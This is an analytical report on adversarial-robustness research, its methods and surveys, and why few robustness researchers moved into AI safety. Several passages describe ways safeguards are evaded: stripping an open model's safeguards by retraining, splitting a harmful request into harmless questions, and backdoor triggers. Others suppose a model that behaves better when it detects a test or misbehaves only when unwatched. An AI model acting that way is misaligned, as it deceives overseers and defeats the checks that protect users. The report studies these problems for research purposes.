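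Some of their examples concern what should count as an attack. A model may repeat a harmful paragraph when asked, but the user who supplied it learns nothing new. Attackers can also do more than before. Researchers studying image classifiers assumed that attackers couldn't retrain them, since anyone could ruin a classifier's accuracy that way. But an attacker can retrain a downloadable language model to remove its safeguards, and doesn't mind if it gets worse at everything else.

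Measuring success is harder too. If a defence filters answers with a model much like the one that judges them, both will miss the same harmful answers and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. Companies also change their models unannounced, so a researcher may be unable to repeat last month's experiment. Skilled people still find worse failures than automatic searches do, whereas the reverse was true for images. Later tests of language model defences have often shown that the original evaluations overestimated the defences' robustness.

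Rando and colleagues also considered several objections. One is that the field only seems to be doing badly because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a chatbot can refuse to explain bomb-making to anyone, whereas a classifier must label real guacamole "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. They replied that a user can split a harmful request into harmless questions and combine the answers.

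Some researchers think that several imperfect safeguards together may be good enough. Rando and his co-authors accepted that layered safeguards have protected users, but they worried that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, and said that secrecy has led to serious security failures before.

The most important objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The four researchers accepted that this may be true on average but argued that worst-case behaviour had barely improved. Their distinction is sound and fits Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, since even the most resistant model would hinder casual misuse but not stop a patient attacker. The new subtitle is therefore stronger than the paper supports. Prompt injection is also a partial exception to the paper's criticisms of measurement, because tests such as AgentDojo can check exactly whether an agent carried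 out the attacker's instruction.

Rando and colleagues recommended that researchers state in every paper whether the work exposes a real danger or tries to advance scientific understanding. For scientific work, they preferred narrow problems with exact definitions. Such work is close to the research on small input changes that Gilmer and Goodfellow criticised in 2018 for having no realistic attacker. Researchers who follow the recommendation would at least stop presenting it as protection for real products.

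### What did not carry over

Limits on how much an input could be changed had let testers assume that the correct label stayed the same. These limits were the first thing to lose their purpose, because a chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb no matter how far the prompt is from an ordinary sentence.

Most proofs depended on those limits, including the certified defences of Steinhardt, Kolter and their colleagues. Proofs of that kind need a size limit and a precise definition of failure. Their guarantees were narrow even for images. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, randomised smoothing usually certifies only changes so small that a person would not notice even larger ones. Engineers can still prove properties of the ordinary software around a language model, such as the software in CaMeL.

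Adversarial training carried over in a weaker form. Mądry's group could search for nearly the worst permitted change to an input and train against it. Developers of language models mostly train against attacks they already know, which gives little assurance against new ones.

### Redwood Research's experiment

Safety researchers could use robustness methods without recruiting robustness specialists. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, tried adversarial training on a problem that resembled its long-term concern. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) sought a system that would never fail catastrophically. Paul Christiano, whose interest in adversarial methods came from his alignment work, proposed the project. None of the robustness researchers covered in this report was an author, though Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind commented on a draft.

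The experiment used injury to a fictional character as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. Any other continuation was allowed, and attackers could make their stories as strange as they wanted.

Redwood first trained the classifier on about 166,000 examples from fan fiction, labelled by paid workers. It then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, people wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, which added 1,492 training examples. In the second, GPT-3 reworded those examples, which added 12,514. In the third, people added another 4,904 using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would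 lower it. The tool used the gradient to find these words, much as an attack on an image classifier finds the pixels to change.

Training made attacks slower. With the tool, people needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In one example that fooled the original classifier, someone tells a character to look at an injured hand and adds, "It's your only one!" The worst failure in a sample from the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died.

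Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The researchers collected about 100,000 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of these, and the retrained versions missed two or three. Most of this reliability came from a very strict threshold. The classifier blocked any text it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, so it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless text. Readers still liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

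Ziegler and colleagues reported the weaknesses openly. Their paid workers tended to find borderline cases, but when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found much more obvious injuries. Someone who can cause a "catastrophe" in 26 minutes also faces little obstacle. And two misses in 2,447 is about 800 per million, which would be far too many if each were a real disaster.

The experiment shows that the method was easy to borrow. Redwood adapted the cycle of attack and retraining to text, dropped the limit on how much an attack could change the input, and used people to find attacks where automatic search would not work. It also faced the old problem of knowing whether a failed attack means the system is safe. Its researchers were unusually cautious about that, perhaps because they had set out to rule out every failure and could see they had not.

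### What worst-case thinking misses

In his 2024 talk, Carlini argued that attacks are informative even for people who do not fear attackers. If someone who is trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model will not start deceiving users by chance. The reasoning is simple. Let h(x) be 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it does not. For any set of inputs,

average of h(x) ≤ maximum of h(x)

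If a system survives every possible attack, its maximum failure rate is zero. Its average failure rate must then be zero too, so the system is also safe from harmful inputs that occur by chance.

In practice nobody knows the maximum, only the worst input that testers have found. The gap matters especially for a model with aims of its own, which might misbehave only in circumstances that testers can't easily create, such as when it has access to a company's real accounts. A search would also be very unlikely to find a trigger like Rando and Tramèr's secret word.

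A tester also has to recognise a failure. Ziegler and colleagues assumed that people could reliably do so during training. That is reasonable when the failure is an injury in a story, but much less so when it is a lie the tester believes or a plan in which every step looks harmless. In those cases the tester may record 0 when h(x) is 1, and a stronger attack doesn't correct that error.

Another assumption is that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. An image classifier has no way to do otherwise. A language model may detect signs of a test and behave better, so the test inputs are not a fair sample of the inputs that matter. Retraining a model on every failure that testers find could make this worse if the model learns to recognise the tests instead of changing its aims.

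Worst-case tests can also mislead researchers about how a model behaves when no one is attacking it. A model that gives in to a clever jailbreak is following the attacker's aims, so its failure is little evidence of what it would do if left alone. A developer could also make a model almost impossible to jailbreak without learning how it behaves on a long task with nobody watching. To study that, researchers have to observe models when no one is pushing them to fail, as Gray Swan's cheating test does, or look for signs of deception inside the model, as Steinhardt's Transluce hopes to do.

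## Why most robustness researchers did not move

Most people who learned these habits never applied them to AI safety. Nobody seems to have counted robustness researchers, but their papers give a rough idea of how many there are.

### How large the two fields are

For years Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018), a reading guide he last updated in November 2019, put the total at more than 1,000. The list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages* by the Network Security Laboratory at Waseda University. The laboratory has continued the list with a classifier trained on the original entries. By 1 September 2026 the classifier had found 2,806 more papers, 226 of them from August.

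That makes about 16,500 papers in total. The first 20 entries for August on Network Security Laboratory's page have 90 authors, an average of 4.5 each. If that is typical, the papers have about 74,000 author credits. Even if the average researcher has seven credits, more than 10,000 people have worked on the subject. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, partly because the classifier also includes papers on related subjects such as poisoned training data.

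AI safety employs far fewer people. A September 2025 tally of organisations came to about 620 people doing technical safety research and 490 doing policy and other non-technical work. It missed many university researchers and Chinese groups, and included only 85 technical researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, by Mentat, gives the figures behind this remark, which are roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. Replacing the 85 with Olson's 373 raises the technical total to about 900, though Mentat points out that Olson's column does not define what counts as safety work.

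Even if all 900 had once studied robustness, more than nine in ten robustness researchers would not have moved into safety jobs. If the robustness field is only half as large as estimated, the share would still be more than four in five. These figures count only people with jobs at safety organisations or on safety teams, so they leave out anyone who took up a safety topic without changing jobs.

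### Two author lists

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) are well-known papers whose authors moved at a much higher rate. The first has seven authors and the second has nine. Goodfellow worked on both, so there are 15 people in total. Some of them may have changed jobs since the dates in the table.

| Researcher | Paper | Latest known role | Took up safety? |
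|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Szegedy | 2013 | Math Inc., 2025 (automated mathematics) | No sign |
| Wojciech Zaremba | 2013 | OpenAI, 2025 | Partly |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2013 | Head of Safe Superintelligence, 2025 | Yes |
| Joan Bruna | 2013 | Professor at New York University (theory of deep learning) | No sign |
| Dumitru Erhan | 2013 | Google DeepMind (video generation) | No sign |
| Rob Fergus | 2013 | Head of Meta's FAIR laboratory, 2025 | No sign |
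| Ian Goodfellow | Both | Google DeepMind, 2025 (fusion power) | No sign |
| Nicholas Carlini | 2019 | Anthropic, 2026 | Yes |
| Anish Athalye | 2019 | Co-founder of Cleanlab (finding errors in data) | No sign |
| Nicolas Papernot | 2019 | Co-director of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, 2025 | Yes, by job |
| Wieland Brendel | 2019 | Research group leader in Tübingen (robust machine learning) | No sign |
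| Jonas Rauber | 2019 | None confirmed | Unknown |
| Dimitris Tsipras | 2019 | Named author of an OpenAI report, 2024 | Unclear |
| Aleksander Mądry | 2019 | Leaving OpenAI for a venture on the economic effects of AI | For a time |
| Alexey Kurakin | 2019 | Google, 2023 (privacy) | No sign |

One of the seven authors from 2013 clearly took up safety, and Zaremba did so in part. Three of the nine from 2019 have held safety jobs. Together, that makes four of 15 people, or five counting Zaremba.

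Sutskever was already well known in 2013 for helping build AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and became its chief scientist. In July 2023 he and Jan Leike set up the company's Superalignment team to find ways to control systems much smarter than people. That November he joined other board members in removing Sam Altman as chief executive, and within days said he regretted it. He left in May 2024 and a month later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which intends to make no other product until it has built a safe superintelligent system.

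Superalignment began ten years after the paper on adversarial examples. Sutskever spent most of that decade helping to build increasingly capable models, which is a likelier source of his concern than his work on adversarial examples.

Zaremba was a doctoral student when he co-wrote the 2013 paper, and he also co-founded OpenAI. He led its robotics team and later worked on models that write code. In 2025 he returned to robustness as first author of an OpenAI study, which found that reasoning models often resisted attacks better when they were given more time to reason. His topic is now close to safety, but he spent most of the years between the two papers on capabilities.

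These 15 people are not typical of robustness researchers. If four out of every 15 robustness researchers had moved, more than 2,500 would be in safety, about three times the size of the whole technical safety field. Several of the 15 worked at Google Brain or OpenAI when safety researchers sat nearby. They were also famous enough to get offers that a student with two papers doesn't get. OpenAI asked Mądry to build a team, and Canada needed a well-known scientist for its institute.

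### A problem of security and reliability

Many robustness researchers did not think they were studying an early form of misaligned AI. The evidence for this is good, because they often wrote down their aims. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues gave three reasons for studying defences, and none of them was risk from advanced AI.

Carlini returned to the question in 2022, in the slides for a talk titled *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. The slides list three things the field might want to improve, which again do not include alignment: general robustness, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks.

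Carlini's slides compare progress in image generation with progress in robustness. Between 2014 and 2022, image generators improved so much that one could produce a convincing picture of a corgi riding a bicycle through Times Square. Over roughly the same period, image classifiers remained about as easy to attack as before. Carlini also compared his field with cryptography, where researchers took less than six years to arrive at AES, a cipher he called "basically perfect". Robustness researchers had already worked for longer than that and were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

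He did see some progress. Researchers had learned how to test a defence properly if they tried hard enough, and certified defences had begun to work on full-size photographs, which surprised him more than any other result. He also previewed an experiment in which a diffusion model, an image generator that came from ordinary capabilities research, competed with networks that specialists had spent six years making robust.

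One of Carlini's slides reads, "Who even is the adversary here?" Gilmer and colleagues had asked much the same question four years earlier. Carlini thought the field still had a chance with practical attacks, and called for more work on systems that people actually use. His example was a 2019 defence that answers the first few queries in an attack and then responds, "You are being evil", though he said he didn't believe it worked. A researcher who agreed with him in 2022 would have moved towards ordinary computer security and away from alignment.

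Recent paper titles are consistent with this. The papers that the Network Security Laboratory lists for August 2026 include attacks on malware detectors, network monitors, traffic-sign recognition, chest X-rays and thermal cameras. Papernot co-wrote one of the malware papers, a year after he started his safety role. The laboratory also keeps a second list, dating back to 2013, on the security of self-driving cars, drones and robots.

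Titles don't reveal motives, as Hendrycks's benchmarks show. The claim that this view of the subject kept people from moving is also only an inference. Carlini and Song both held the view but moved once language models made attacks worth carrying out.

### Doubts about advanced AI

When the robustness field was forming, most machine learning researchers thought human-level AI was decades away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Their combined forecast, from May and June 2016, gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

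A survey in late 2019 produced similar dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a forecast of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The 524 participants gave a median chance of only 2% to an extremely bad outcome.

A young researcher who believed these forecasts could reasonably have left the problem for later. But in 2016, 48% of the forecasters wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted it to give less.

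By October 2023, opinion had shifted towards safety. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and 70% of those asked about safety research wanted it to have more priority. Respondents put the date for a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the same as in 2016, and 38% gave a chance of 10% or more.

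The dates depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who estimated the chance that machines would reach this level by particular years gave answers implying a 50% chance within 34 years. For those who instead named the year for a particular chance, the figure was 17 years. When the question concerned every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. Many respondents evidently had no settled view about when advanced AI would arrive, so a firm forecast is unlikely to be what kept them in their field.

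In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to such surveys on other grounds. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024, they instead used an open question to ask 4,260 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI.

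Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk and 4% about alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use at 11%, followed by misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%. Yet 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment, but even among them the figure was about 5%.

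The results of the two surveys are compatible. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and is nearly certain to see misinformation may well name misinformation as the bigger worry. People's answers to an open question about a single worry show what is on their minds, which probably influences their choice of work more than a probability they produce on request. Only about one in 19 of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey, so neither set of percentages should be read too exactly.

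Unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas could also explain some of the doubt. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

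Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts. But some experts may be unfamiliar with those concepts because they aren't worried and so have little reason to read about the subject. Still, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

None of these surveys reports the views of robustness researchers separately. The closest evidence comes from Vael Gates's interviews with 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022. Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Of the researchers, 55 accepted the argument at some point in the conversation and 40 did not.

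Among computer vision researchers, 57% never accepted the argument, compared with 18% of a mixed group that covered robustness, adversarial learning, security, privacy, fairness and AI safety. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the second included a few who already worked on long-term safety. Still, the interviews provide no evidence that robustness researchers were unusually sceptical. If anything, they were easier to convince than computer vision researchers.

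### Agreeing without moving

Researchers can accept an argument without changing their work because of it. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 54% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and a majority thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

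Gates's interviews are the best direct evidence of researchers' stated reasons. Of 55 researchers who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. That proportion is probably too high for all interviewees, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive.

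The others mostly said they stayed where they were because they had different priorities, interests and skills, and did not see alignment as their problem to solve. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first. Others felt they were too far from the forefront of research to contribute. Five or six months after the interviews, about half of the interviewees said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work.

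Robustness researchers already had the specific question and the examples in current systems that some of Gates's interviewees wanted. Their field had a precise problem, a standard test and pictures of failures, while alignment offered little of this in early 2022. Most of the interviewees worked on other subjects, so applying their reasons to robustness researchers is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

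### Papers without much progress

Robustness was also a good subject for publishing. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had all appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A new defence could therefore earn its designers a major publication even if it did not work, and someone who broke it a few months later could publish a paper about that too.

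The rate of publication did not fall when progress slowed. Carlini's list grew by an average of about 180 papers a month between November 2019 and September 2025, and its continuation has added about 240 a month since then. The continuation uses a different method, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but there is no sign that the levelling-off of the best scores, or Carlini's talk of a crisis, drove people out of the subject.

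It is less certain that publications kept individual researchers in the field. *My Research Journey Part 1*, an essay by a researcher much less well known than Carlini or Mądry, describes having trouble publishing. The researcher began a doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2017 and tried to make image classifiers robust by imitating the human visual system. None of the designs improved much on earlier ones under strong attacks. "I barely published any paper for over two years," the researcher recalls.

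The rewards for publishing on robustness are a better explanation for the field's continued growth than for any one person's decision to stay. It was easiest to publish steadily for people who tested their defences weakly or wrote about attacks. Those who tested their defences rigorously could find the subject unproductive, which gave them a reason to leave. Researchers could also publish safety papers at the same conferences as robustness papers, as Hendrycks and Gleave did.

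### Few posts and an unfamiliar culture

Someone who wanted an academic career in safety had few groups to join. In the 2025 tally, roughly 130 of the 620 technical researchers belonged to university groups. A member of one such group objected that the count had missed many academics, including nearly half of that group's own staff. Even if the true figure is two or three times as high, it is small compared with the thousands of people who write robustness papers. In 2022, the same method gave only about 300 technical researchers, including those outside universities.

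The well-documented shortage of posts would have affected students and postdoctoral researchers most. It cannot explain why most established professors kept to their old subject, because a professor with a permanent job can change subject without applying for anything, as Song and Kolter did. Safety organisations have also had too few senior people to supervise all the juniors who want to join, so an experienced robustness researcher should have been welcome.

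Another possible deterrent was AI safety's link to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Open Philanthropy, which funded much early safety research, grew out of the movement. Many effective altruists consider AI far more dangerous than most machine learning researchers do. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a gathering linked to the movement gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% to a similarly bad outcome from AI, although their question had no end date.

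A difference that large could make robustness researchers see safety as other people's cause. Field describes online debate about the risk as increasingly tribal, with each side calling the other names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by their colleagues to philosophical arguments. Hendrycks evidently expected this preference when he kept the term "AGI" out of his 2021 paper.

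All of this shows a cultural gap, but there is no direct evidence that any robustness researcher stayed away from safety because of the movement. Mądry, Tsipras and Santurkar were comfortable enough with it to accept grants from Open Philanthropy.

### Where the jobs were

Companies wanted people with robustness training for many kinds of work. Olson counts about 28 other employees for each full-time safety employee at the four leading laboratories. Many of those other employees are not researchers, but a newcomer who took whichever technical job was open would still usually end up outside safety. Hadi Salman, for example, went to work on more capable models. Robustness researchers could also go into commercial security, since companies that sell fraud detectors, malware filters or driver assistance need people who know how such systems fail.

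The number of openings outside safety is enough to explain much of why most robustness researchers did not move into it. Pay may also have drawn many of them out of universities, but that is an inference, because the available evidence covers how many jobs there were and not what they paid. Pay is a poor explanation for choosing capabilities over safety within the same company, unless the company pays its safety researchers much less.

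### China, Europe and Japan

Most researchers who moved in the early years worked in or near San Francisco or Boston. Researchers elsewhere had different employers and funders, and fewer colleagues who talked about risks from advanced AI.

Network Security Laboratory in Tokyo, which continued Carlini's list, is an example. Its website lists projects on malware analysis and the security of self-driving cars and internet-connected devices, all paid for by Japanese public research programmes. Grants like these support robustness research as a branch of computer security, so a laboratory that depends on them has no financial reason to reframe its work as AI safety. The Open Philanthropy grants at MIT and Stanford did give American groups such a reason.

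One website from Japan is little evidence about China or Europe, and we can still mostly only infer how funders there affected researchers' choices. There is better evidence that researchers in Asia did not think advanced AI was further away. In 2016, survey respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Grace and colleagues found a significant difference in the same direction in 2022 and 2023. Expecting advanced AI soon was evidently not enough to make someone work on its dangers, and could equally be a reason to help build it.

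Some of the apparent gap may also come from who does the counting. The 2025 tally included a group of about ten people at Peking University but left out other Chinese groups, including at least one in Beijing that explicitly works on safety. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their survey only in English, and 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China.

By 2026, Andriushchenko was leading a safety group in Tübingen, where Brendel worked on robust machine learning, and Tramèr's group in Zurich was studying attacks on AI agents. A European robustness researcher who wants to move into safety no longer has to emigrate, but that was much less true when most of today's established researchers were choosing their subjects.

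### Changing the topic and keeping the aim

An important objection to all these explanations is that many robustness researchers did move, but only after 2022 and without joining a safety organisation. They switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models. At least a dozen titles in the August 2026 list mention jailbreaks or prompt injection, and others concern poisoned documents, harmful agents and robots that take instructions in words. Several use "alignment", but only in the narrow sense of keeping a model from answering harmful requests. The classifier learned from the older list, so it probably misses some of the newest work.

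*My Research Journey* describes such a change first-hand. After two years with almost no papers, the researcher decided that attacks on digital images were "sort of a 'toy setting'" and turned in 2020 to attacks on systems in the physical world. This work was more successful, and two of the papers earned talks at leading conferences. After the rise of language models, the researcher took a postdoctoral position at Berkeley and began to study jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to the essay, many people in related fields made the same change because the safety and security of language models was a more immediate and practical problem.

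The researcher's reasons in the essay concern which research problems are real, solvable and worth publishing on. The researcher does not mention fearing that a capable system might pursue its own aims. The same pattern of broken defences soon appeared with language models, and the researcher concluded that the field was treating symptoms and needed a new way to train models, perhaps one based on cause and effect. The researcher's long-term goal is to contribute to an artificial general intelligence that is "smart enough and responsible enough to benefit humanity".

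That last phrase shows how hard it is to sort people into those who moved and those who didn't. Any alignment researcher would share the hope it expresses, but its author wants to help build such a system and sees robustness as a way to test how well models understand the world. The essay is also one person's account, written afterwards and polished with a language model, so the order of the projects is better evidence than the wording.

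If safety includes preventing misuse, a robustness researcher moves into it with their first paper on jailbreaks. That same researcher has not yet moved if safety means working on alignment's original concern, which is what a system itself will try to do. The large majority of robustness researchers have not moved by this second standard, though an unknown but probably substantial number of them now attack and defend the same chatbots as safety teams do.
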